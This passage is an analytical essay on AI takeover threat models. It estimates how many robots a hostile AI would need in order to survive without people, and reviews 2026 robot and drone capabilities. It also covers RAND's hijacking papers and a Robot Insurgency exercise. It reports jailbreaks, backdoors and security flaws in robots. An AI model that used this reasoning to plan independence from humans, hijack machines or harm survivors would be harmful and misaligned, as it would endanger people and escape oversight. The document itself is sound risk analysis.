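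Neither forecast rests on a careful count of the jobs that people still do. Cotra wants someone to make one, covering every stage from the power station to the chip factory, and to track how it changes. Until then, the disagreement is largely about how much a very intelligent AI could speed up physical work, and analogies with delivery robots can't settle that. Even Lee's median is around 2076, so an estimate of extinction risk for this century has to allow for self-sufficient AI on either view. An estimate for the next five years could reasonably give it little weight.

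An AI is also unlikely to become self-sufficient all at once. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that an AI's dependence on resources that humans control can decline in stages. In its example, machines build an industry on Mars that needs fewer and fewer supplies from Earth, which would make the AI less exposed to human interference without a war. This would take decades at least, but the same gradual decline could happen on Earth, without a clear point at which people stopped being necessary.

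### The industrial explosion

Robots could become numerous enough to replace human workers through the feedback loop behind Davidson and Hadshar's "industrial explosion". Today, a country that doubles its factories gains little unless it can also find workers for them, but factories could make robots to do that work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that doubling the inputs to such an economy would more than double its output, because twice as many AIs would also find ways to make production more efficient.

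People would have to build the first general-purpose robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally machines manufacture things with atomic precision.

A simple formula shows how much the speed of the loop matters. If the number of robots doubles every d years, the time it takes to grow from R₀ to R is

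t = d × log₂(R/R₀).

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or about ten years if each doubling takes a year. Published doubling times range from a week to decades.

| Doubling time | What it describes | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Today's world economy, according to AI 2027 | 200 years |
| Nearly 2 years | Binder's automated economy, without fossil fuels | Nearly 20 years |
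| 20 months | Binder's automated economy, reinvesting half its output | 17 years |
| 1 year | Binder's automated economy at its fastest, and AI 2027's robot economy | 10 years |
| 1 week | A fast case that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 10 weeks |

Binder's estimates have the firmest basis. He used official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast the whole system could copy itself if machines did all the work. He found that it would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction time. This is much faster than today's growth, mainly because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, while an automated economy could reinvest far more. He assumes no new technology, which probably makes the estimate cautious. But he also assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and that robots can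 therefore do the physical work, which Lee doubts.

The formula also works poorly for the early years, when the doubling time is changing. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double, while electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robots would multiply much faster at first because there are so few of them, reaching tens of millions within a few years. At the other extreme, nobody has built anything like a general-purpose factory that doubles every week, and growth that fast would soon be limited by natural resources.

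Breakdowns can stop the loop of robots building robots. Suppose a group of robots could double in a year if none failed. If the robots last less than about 17 months on average, the group shrinks because they fail faster than the others can replace them. If they last five years, the group doubles about every 17 months instead of every 12. Lee's complaint about elbow motors is therefore about more than cost, since a robot that lasts a week would have to help build its replacement within that week.

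An industrial explosion could also happen long before AI was self-sufficient. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. Automating 95% of the work is therefore almost as good for growth as automating all of it. But an AI that killed everyone at that stage would lose the people doing the other 5%, which might include climbing utility poles and fixing the robots. Lee expects such an economy, with machines doing 95–99% of most jobs and people doing the rest. An economy with many robots could therefore still depend on human workers for quite a long time.

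### How many robots would be enough to rebuild?

An AI might not need a complete robot economy on the day it killed everyone. It could start with a smaller one and build the rest before its chips wore out. With T years in which to do this, the formula gives the smallest number of robots it could start with:

R₀ = R / 2^(T/d).

Suppose the AI needs 100 million robots, the lower of Lee's two numbers, and its chips last six years. If the robots double every year, their number can grow 64-fold in that time, so the AI must start with about 1.6 million. If they double every two years, their number grows only eightfold, and the AI must start with 12.5 million. If a million robots would be enough to run everything, the AI might need as few as 16,000 at the start with yearly doubling. If machines doubled every week, one could become 100 million in about 27 weeks, so scenarios with microscopic self-copying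 machines avoid the need for a large starting stock.

These starting numbers are probably too low. The calculation treats all robots as interchangeable, but the first ones must do every essential job and keep the electricity on from the first day. They would also inherit factories designed for human workers, with suppliers on several continents. Still, a starting stock of a few million isn't absurdly large if companies are already making tens of millions. An AI that waited for an industrial explosion would have much better odds than one that attacked at the beginning of it.

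### Which outcomes need robots?

AI could take control without robots if it kept people alive. Cotra's post is less strict about this than Coefficient Giving's summary of her view. She thinks AI systems could plausibly "maintain robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks", and she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before adopting safeguards. Turchin agrees that an AI could rule without robots by enslaving people.

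He also thinks an AI without robots could kill everyone and itself. That would take a disaster that kills everyone without further action by the AI, such as the release of the gases that RAND's team considered, because nothing would hunt down survivors once the AI lost power.

An AI with plenty of robots and spare parts might last long enough to hunt down the survivors before breaking down for lack of new chips. It would need machines that can find them, but it wouldn't have to be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

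Only extinction followed by lasting AI control requires machines that can do all the work people now do to keep AI running. RAND's team made survival without human maintainers one of its four requirements. The machines could be different from today's robots. Cotra thinks small, partly biological machines that copy themselves might come first. Until machines that can do this work exist, an analysis that predicts extinction and lasting AI control without mentioning them overstates the near-term danger. Once they exist, AI's dependence on people is no longer a reason to expect it to keep us alive.

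## How capable and how numerous are robots and drones in 2026?

In 2022, when Yudkowsky and Karnofsky described how AI might defeat humanity, no general-purpose robot on the market could do much, so an analysis limited to existing technology could reasonably leave such robots out. In 2026, manufacturers are shipping thousands of humanoid robots, and the language models behind ordinary chatbots can steer them.

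A scenario limited to existing technology can therefore now include some robots, but not one that can repair a power line on its own, if no such robot exists yet. So we need to know which jobs today's machines can do, how reliably they do them, and how many there are.

### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model chooses each movement by a rule that roboticists call a policy, which we can write as

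a = π(o, g),

where o is what the robot observes (camera images and usually the positions of its joints), g is the goal in plain words, and a is the next short burst of movement. The robot makes the movement, looks again and applies the rule again. If a cup slips, the next image shows it in its new place, and a good policy reaches for it there.

Developers usually build a policy by training a large model on broad data and then fine-tuning it on examples of a particular job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model. Some begin with a model that already understands images and text, while others begin with one that generates video, or with recordings of real or simulated robots. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated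 ones, and found that on nearly every task a pretrained model did at least as well as a model trained only for that task.

A shortage of data seems to limit these models more than a shortage of computing power. Chatbots could learn from trillions of words already online, but there was no comparable record of physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet glass. To produce that data, someone usually has to steer a robot through a task repeatedly while it records. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time in the easy version of the task. In a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time with 3,000 demonstrations.

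Since September 2026, general language models have also been able to control robots capably, using the robots' cameras to work out what to do. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who gave the company's GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that the same model, controlling a real two-armed robot, succeeded in 90% of trials of a hard object-selection task, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. Each attempt cost about $5, and the testers had to adjust the set-up because the model was slow to respond.

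If this keeps working, the shortage of robot data will matter less than it seemed to a year ago, because robots will get some of their skill from models that companies are improving for other reasons.

### Language models in charge of a body

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (late November 2026) may be the most informative test so far. The firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from homes and light industry. A model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, such as a new melody to play or a different shelf to fill.

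OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. Every model walked the robot to its destination every time. Astra also succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor.

Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and the other six account for 21 successes in 60 attempts. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack. The 61% average combines tasks the robot nearly always completes with others it hardly ever does, so it is not a good estimate of the chance that Astra could do a typical job. The robot was also simulated, so it could not overheat or break a finger.

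Another simulated contest, RoboColiseum, showed a similar split in October. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, four leading language models easily beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding. But all four lost to a specialised policy at handling objects, in tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial a model recognised a cooking pot but picked it up so awkwardly that it failed. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble.

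This kind of control can also be slow. In the contest, one set of instruction-following tasks took an average of 32.5 minutes each, and 58 minutes when the testers removed the feedback about how far each movement had missed. That might be fast enough for tidying a room, but it would be far too slow for catching a moving object.

The recent rate of improvement is more striking than the scores. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot policies by the odds that one beats another. On that scale, the best policy improved more than ninefold in the three months to November, after improving 2.4-fold in the year before. A ninefold improvement in odds turns an even chance into a 90% chance, so it doesn't mean that a robot can do nine times as many things. But on five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes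 at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from excitement about them, but it finds that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It calculates that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best system will finish 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and two new language models produced much of the improvement. Still, assessments of robots from last summer probably need to be checked again.

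### A car factory and fourteen tasks

On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced its newest vision-language-action model. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable. The company worked with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik to try it on car production lines in Hungary and Germany, a harder test than a simulation. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order required for production. One model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

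凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google didn't disclose how many trials there were, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving, so we can't tell whether the robot could replace a worker. Apptronik's chief executive, whose company sells robots, told 宋 (*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026) that after a few weeks of extra training, performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. This is encouraging if true, because many robots fail in the move from laboratory to factory.

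The same model did less well at some jobs that look simpler. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The model's predecessor scored 0%, 29% and 0% on these tasks.

Even with a 96% success rate, a robot is likely to fail somewhere in a long series of tasks, which matters if nobody is there to help. If it must do n such tasks in a row, each with the same chance p of success, and one failure stops everything, its chance of completing them all is pⁿ. At 96%, that chance falls to about half after 17 tasks. At 99.9%, it takes nearly 700 tasks to fall that far. In a car factory, a person picks up the dropped bracket and the line carries on. A robot that can notice and fix its own mistakes also avoids the problem, which is why developers care so much about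 recovery.

In a broader study, Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks and judged how close the best available robot of any shape was to doing each one without human control.

| Rating in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
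| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |

According to Rivière and Denain, robots do well where somebody controls the surroundings or where small errors don't matter. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course and still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass with that much error. Warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time partly because companies arrange the warehouse around them. As of February, no robot had attempted the full computer-assembly task, and the closest any had come to assembling furniture was holding planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

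The study came out before the autumn's language models, so some of its ratings are probably too low. Astra's perfect record at fitting parts from a conveyor would have been surprising in February, even in simulation. The study is still useful because it is broad and assesses whether a robot can do a whole job, while a company can make an excellent video from only a small part of one.

### Unfamiliar places

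A robot foundation model is supposed to cope with things it hasn't seen before, which researchers call transfer. Rivière and Denain think a lack of transfer is the main thing keeping robots out of most jobs, and that we shouldn't assume a robot has this skill until someone has shown it. The clearest success came from the American company Physical Intelligence, whose robots tidied bedrooms and folded clothes in homes that were not in their training data.

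*具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the best models succeed more than 97% of the time on LIBERO, a popular robotics benchmark with fixed scenes, but that on two more varied benchmarks one leading model scored 47.4 and another succeeded 53.9% of the time. The models and tasks differed, so unfamiliar surroundings may not explain the whole drop. Still, the gap is large enough to be a good reason to doubt that a robot with a near-perfect score in fixed scenes would do as well elsewhere.

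Robots' ability to work in unfamiliar places matters more in an extinction scenario than in business. A company can keep its robots in the warehouse where they work well. An AI looking for isolated survivors would have to send machines into caves, forests and houses, and an AI repairing a damaged power grid would face different damage at each site.

### Brooks's objection and a robot that can use a key

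Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is probably the best-known sceptic about humanoid robots. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that robots won't learn to use their hands skilfully from videos of people, as companies are trying to teach them to do, because videos don't record what the person feels. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Robots have nothing close to that, and researchers have no good way of recording touch. Brooks also warned that a full-size walking robot is dangerous to stand near because of the energy it carries when it falls.

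Later results partly address this. That same month another roboticist, Benjie Holson, published 15 challenges for humanoids. Most were chores, such as hanging up a dress shirt or unlocking a door with a key, because he thought sport and dancing were the wrong things to test. He expected robots to need years to complete them. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. Holson had thought that turning a key would be especially hard for a robot that can't sense force, so cameras can evidently compensate for a missing sense of touch better than he expected.

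But the company's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across these challenges. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key the right way up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Brooks was right that hands are difficult, but he may have been wrong that training on images would get nowhere, given the autumn's progress.

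His safety objection matters little here. Robots that hurt people when they fall over will sell slowly, which affects how many robots companies build, but the risk of injuring people wouldn't deter a hostile AI from using them.

### Running is easier than repairing

In April 2026 a humanoid made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, won Beijing's robot half-marathon in about 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human world record. The winner a year earlier had taken about two hours and 40 minutes. This is evidence that the legs, motors and cooling of some humanoids are now good enough for fast long-distance running.

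It isn't evidence about much else, because the robot ran on a prepared road, with engineers to look after it, and didn't have to use its hands. Running is also easier to practise in simulation than handling things, because a foot meets the ground in much the same way at every step. At another competition in August, a Unitree robot came last in its 100-metre heat in 12.41 seconds, which is faster than most people will ever run, and 虎嗅网 reports that this alarmed investors. They were probably wrong to care, because robots don't need to sprint to be useful.

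Endurance is a more serious limit. In February the best four-legged robots could work for about two hours before recharging, and high-endurance flying and underwater drones lasted about as long. Wheeled robots could work for 10 to 20 hours but struggled on slopes and rough ground. Most robots were also between three and ten times slower than a person. Rivière and Denain think this slowness is tolerable because a robot can make up for it by working 20 hours a day, but it would need somewhere to charge. That would be a minor problem in a city with a working grid, but it could make it impossible for a robot to search a mountain range after the grid has failed.

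There is very little evidence about robots repairing things, and almost none about robots repairing other robots. The closest evidence is probably from cable work. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, which is hard because flexible cables twist and sag. But these robots make the same connection on the same product in a well-lit factory, while a repairer has to find the fault first and may have to remove other parts to reach it. Some robots can keep going with a jammed motor or a missing limb, which would help a fleet last longer, but someone would eventually have to replace the motor.

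### Five million arms and a few thousand workers

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that factories were using 5 million robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is steady growth but far slower than an industrial explosion.

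Most of these five million machines are arms fixed in one place that repeat a single task, such as welding the same joint. An AI could use them inside a working factory, but they can't leave it or do a job that nobody has set them up for. Robots that move around are less common. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reproduces the federation's count of almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, of which about 117,500 moved goods. Only about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold that year, and CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) reports that most buyers wanted them for developing AI models.

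Humanoid sales have grown very fast since. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) cites a count by the market research firm Counterpoint, which found that more than 16,000 were shipped between July and September 2026, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary a good deal. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and just over 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites nearly 25,000 from another firm, IDC. The counts probably differ partly because they include different robots. The federation's 7,000 includes only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres, and many of the bestsellers are smaller.

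How buyers use them matters more for this subject. 杨 (2026) reports Counterpoint's breakdown of first-half shipments in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. More than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and about 19% went to guiding visitors and serving in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, so only about 4,000 of the 22,000 humanoids shipped went to factories and warehouses. Many humanoids still need a person to steer them remotely for part of their work.

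In the earlier example, an AI needed to start with about 1.6 million robots to rebuild before its chips wore out. At the end of 2026 the world has far fewer humanoids than that, and most are used for dancing or greeting customers, or are kept in laboratories. But shipments in the first half of the year were almost four times those in the first half of 2025. If they kept quadrupling every year, yearly shipments would pass 1.6 million in 2029. They probably won't, because it's much easier to quadruple a few thousand than a few hundred thousand, and demand for robots that perform must have a limit. Still, we can't assume in estimates for the 2030s that robots will be scarce.

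### Millions of drones, mostly with pilots

There are far more drones than humanoid robots. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and Russia about 1.5 million, according to their governments, and Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy around 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate, but even half of these numbers would be very large. Chinese companies make most of the world's consumer drones, along with many of the motors, batteries and other parts that both armies depend on. Beijing publishes no comparable figure for military drones, so any yearly total for China would be a guess.

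Yearly production is a poor guide to how many drones are ready to use on a given day. Most small attack drones are destroyed in their first strike, and jamming brings down many others before they reach a target. They also have short ranges and need soldiers nearby to prepare and launch them. A military can hold a front line with two million drones a year and still not have a fleet that could search a continent.

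It's harder to establish how much these drones do without a person. A drone might find its own way, recognise a vehicle or decide to attack it, and armies have automated these steps to very different degrees. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that people in Ukraine still made the decision to attack. Software mostly helped with navigation and the final approach, where it could keep a drone on course after jamming had cut off the pilot. Bondar estimated that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A gain that large from a modest amount of autonomy gives both armies a strong reason to add more.

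There seems to be no reliable public count of how many strikes now happen without a human decision, but armies clearly intend to go further. DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) that the Pentagon wants a new command, which would unite its drone efforts, to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Armies rarely create a new command for equipment they expect to stay marginal, though doing so doesn't in itself make the weapons more capable.

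The need for human pilots may limit an AI less than it limits an army. Armies keep people in control partly because they want someone to answer for mistakes. If a language model can steer a humanoid robot around an unfamiliar room, it might also be able to fly a drone, but a model that takes half an hour over a simple task would be far too slow. The AI would also need access to the drones.

### Which roles can machines fill today?

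Armies already kill large numbers of people with robots and drones, so an analyst can't leave these machines out as speculative. Most of them operate under human control and close to a supply line. No army has a fleet that could hunt down the survivors of a pandemic without people to maintain it. The obstacles are endurance, range and maintenance more than the ability to kill, so the number of weapons is a poor measure of how close such a fleet is.

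Robots carry goods in warehouses, deliver meals in a few cities and inspect pipelines on the seabed. Caterpillar and Komatsu have thousands of driverless trucks in remote mines, and Google DeepMind's latest tests included moving liquids with a pipette. An AI that controlled a well-organised site could get a fair amount done there without asking anyone. For a varied job in an ordinary building, it would still do much better to hire a person. At the current rate of improvement, this last judgement is the one most likely to be out of date by the end of 2027.

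Robots do not yet maintain themselves or the infrastructure they depend on without people. They drive some trucks, inspect some power lines and plug in some batteries, but none can keep a power station running, let alone a chip factory, and nobody has shown a group of robots keeping itself in repair. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, predicted in August that robots will be able to do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places in two to three years at the earliest and five to ten at the latest. Even in the places it could handle, a robot that good would fail at about a fifth of its tasks, and an AI that had killed the people who do repairs could not withstand many failures.

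## Could an AI take control of robots that people have already built?

A hostile AI might not need to build its own robots if it could take over machines that people had already made. An AI with no physical form could then control thousands of robots at once. It could hack into them, or, if their owners had already chosen it to run them, it could start giving them different orders.

### "A software update away"

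Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI. Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* lists it as one of the few works on the subject.

The paper defines robots broadly, to include self-driving cars, drones, and household and business machines. Vermeer and colleagues compare these to arms and legs that AI could supply with a brain. They point out that robots of all kinds far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff, who are supposed to protect the public. That comparison isn't very useful, because officials wouldn't have to fight robots one at a time. They could ground a thousand drones with a single order, if the drones still obeyed it.

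For the argument to hold, robots would have to be common, mobile, good with their hands, and equipped with enough onboard computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI). An adversary would also have to find a weakness that many of the robots share. It could then install new software that works out how to carry out its orders, so it wouldn't need a pilot for each machine.

Few robots meet these conditions today. A software update can't make a welding arm mobile if it is fixed to the floor, and Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked robot vacuum could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. An AI running elsewhere could still control a robot that has little computing power, but only while the network between them worked. The paper mainly warns about robots that companies hope to sell later, and it says that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

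Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible harms by who controls the robots and how bad the result is.

| Who controls the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Threats against leaders and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Threats against rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
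| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

The table has no row for an AI acting on its own, but in the text Vermeer and colleagues put misaligned AGI alongside highly capable states as something that could coordinate large-scale attacks. They also say the danger could extend to "humanity", although nothing in the table is close to extinction.

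The most detailed catastrophe they describe is an attack on one industrial region of the United States. It would put about a million people, or one in 8,200 of those alive, at direct risk and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping. If a hundred such attacks happened on the same day and killed everyone at risk, about 1.2% of humanity would die. That would be worse than most wars, but the other 98.8% would survive and would know to avoid robots.

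Vermeer and colleagues also think that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks "if properly applied". They don't quantify the benefits or the risks. Their judgement seems right for a robot vacuum in an office, but we can't add up such judgements to get the risk from all robots. If robots in a million homes share one weakness, a danger that looks negligible in each home could be serious for the country. Vermeer and colleagues allow for this by calling the most capable robots a possible "systemic vulnerability".

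### What two RAND papers leave between them

In a footnote, Vermeer and colleagues set aside the possibility of a hostile nation building its own AI-driven robots for war. That's a sensible limit for a paper about hijacking, because a state already controls its own robots. But it draws attention away from military robots, which would be the most useful machines for a hostile AI to take over. They may already carry weapons, and their designers expect an enemy to try to stop them.

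The footnote's wording doesn't exclude an AI that takes over someone else's military robots. But the paper doesn't analyze this case, since its examples are all civilian.

Vermeer also led RAND's extinction study, which came out four months earlier and covered robots only as a possible aid to other weapons. The robot paper covers what hijacked robots could do to the United States. Neither analyzes what hijacked robots could do after some other disaster had killed most people. They might hunt for survivors or do the maintenance that, according to the extinction study, an AI would need.

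Vermeer and colleagues write in the robot paper that people trained to repair infrastructure might be scarce after an attack if robots had taken over much of that work. Automation could therefore weaken humanity's position in two ways, because an AI would need people less and people would be worse at managing without the machines.

The gap exists because the two papers address different questions for different purposes. But someone who read both could easily assume that RAND had covered robots and extinction together, when one paper covers robots and the other covers extinction.

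### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how the US government might respond if an AI took over machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

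In the first of two turns, the participants learn that a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones and robots, as well as the computers that control water and power, and similar attacks are reported around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack without any human direction. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories, and their motives are unknown.

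The participants badly wanted to know who had attacked, because the best response depended on the answer. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for its next move, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. A government that wrongly blamed China could start a war with the country whose help it most needed.

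They also wanted to switch off only the dangerous machines, but thought the government would be bad at this. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable. Any shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run the machines. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical parts, since a hijacked robot might ignore an instruction to stop.

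The participants also had no prepared plan, no backups for essential services, and no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI. They wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics over a wide area. In one run, they realised that the AI might control the telecommunications they needed to organise a response. In two runs, they discussed the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would destroy machines the country needed.

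Many participants concluded that if a rogue AI had spread as far as the scenario described, it might be "nearly impossible to respond effectively". This is worrying, but the exercise doesn't show how likely an AI is to spread that far, because the scenario assumes that it already has. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find gaps in American preparations, and it is much better evidence about those gaps than about robots.

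Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 participant places, and current or former officials filled the other 17, including 11 in the fourth run. A real National Security Council would have more staff and more than two hours to deliberate. Its members would also have more to lose, which might make them slower to agree to drastic action.

Despite its name, the exercise is mostly about a cyberattack. Smith and colleagues reason that a rogue AI would act through computer networks, at least at first, and most of what the participants asked for would protect or repair networks. The attack affects several systems, including robots and the water supply. The participants didn't have to decide what to do about robots that keep working after the networks and power grid have failed, which are the robots that would matter most for extinction.

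### Evidence that outsiders can take control

Researchers have repeatedly made robots do things that their makers tried to prevent. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes experiments in which he and his colleagues got a range of AI-controlled robots to act dangerously without tampering with the hardware. The robots easily rejected openly harmful commands, but the researchers found ways around those refusals. In *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, DeGeurin (2026) reports that computer scientists planted a hidden fault in an AI model that could make a robot dangerous on cue.

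Barez thinks part of the problem is that robot safety depends on context. A chatbot can follow a rule never to explain how to make a bomb. But a robot makes the same movement whether it pours boiling water into a mug or over a child's hand, so a list of forbidden movements isn't enough to make it safe. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a filter for harmful language can't detect whether an action is physically safe, and that a harmless-sounding instruction can lead to a dangerous action.

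These experiments matter most for an AI that can talk to a robot but can't change its software. An AI that replaced the robot's own model wouldn't need to trick the robot, but it would first have to get past the robot's computer security. There is evidence that this security can be poor.

In February 2026, a software engineer called Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his new robot vacuum with a video game controller, with help from an AI coding assistant. He gained access to other people's vacuums without intending to, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Software engineer creates international security incident over vacuum cleaner control* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that he reached almost 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (OECD, 2026) says that the flaw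 allowed remote control and access to cameras and microphones, and that the manufacturer has since fixed it.

Companies sold a similar number of full-size humanoids, roughly 7,000, worldwide in 2025. If those humanoids had all shared a flaw like this, a person could have gained access to all of them by accident. As far as anyone knows, they didn't share one, and they came from competing manufacturers. But Azdoufal's mistake makes it hard to argue that taking over thousands of robots must require extraordinary skill.

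Humanoids have security flaws too. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes flaws that could give an outsider full control of one version of the G1, the robot that language models steered in Artificial Analysis' simulated test. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the researcher who found them thinks an attack could spread from robot to robot, although he tried this with only two robots in one room. The manufacturer fixed part of the problem before he published, and a later update reportedly blocks the rest.

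Military robots may be no safer. The same article describes three serious flaws in software for a four-legged robot that armed forces use. The flaws could let an intruder steer the robot or lock out its operator, and Spain's national cybersecurity agency knew of no fix. This is some reason to take seriously the case that falls between RAND's two papers, though flaws in one model don't mean that an intruder could take over an army's whole fleet.

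A group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database of such weaknesses on 2 December. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the database's first results. The group assessed 1,134 weaknesses. Attackers could exploit 79.1% of them over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware. About half of the 255 weaknesses specific to robots had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software. The group thinks that 81 of the robot weaknesses could seriously endanger people.

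These figures cover only published flaws, so they don't show what share of robots an attacker could take over. A manufacturer with ten published flaws may have sold very few robots, and a popular robot may have flaws that nobody has found yet. Still, the low rate of confirmed fixes fits Feng and colleagues' complaint that companies put accuracy and cost ahead of security.

Robots may also become harder to protect as they improve. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 500 papers and found that each new ability gives attackers something new to exploit. An attacker can mislead the sensors of a simple device, but if a robot has memory and software tools, an attacker can also give it false memories or make it misuse those tools. Errors at one level of the system can cause failures at the next. The robots open to the most kinds of attack would also be the most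 useful to whoever took them over.

People carried out or directed all of these experiments and accidents, so none of them is a case of an AI deciding to take over robots. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The evidence shows that robots have weaknesses a hostile AI could use if one existed.

### Why hijacked robots might not be much use

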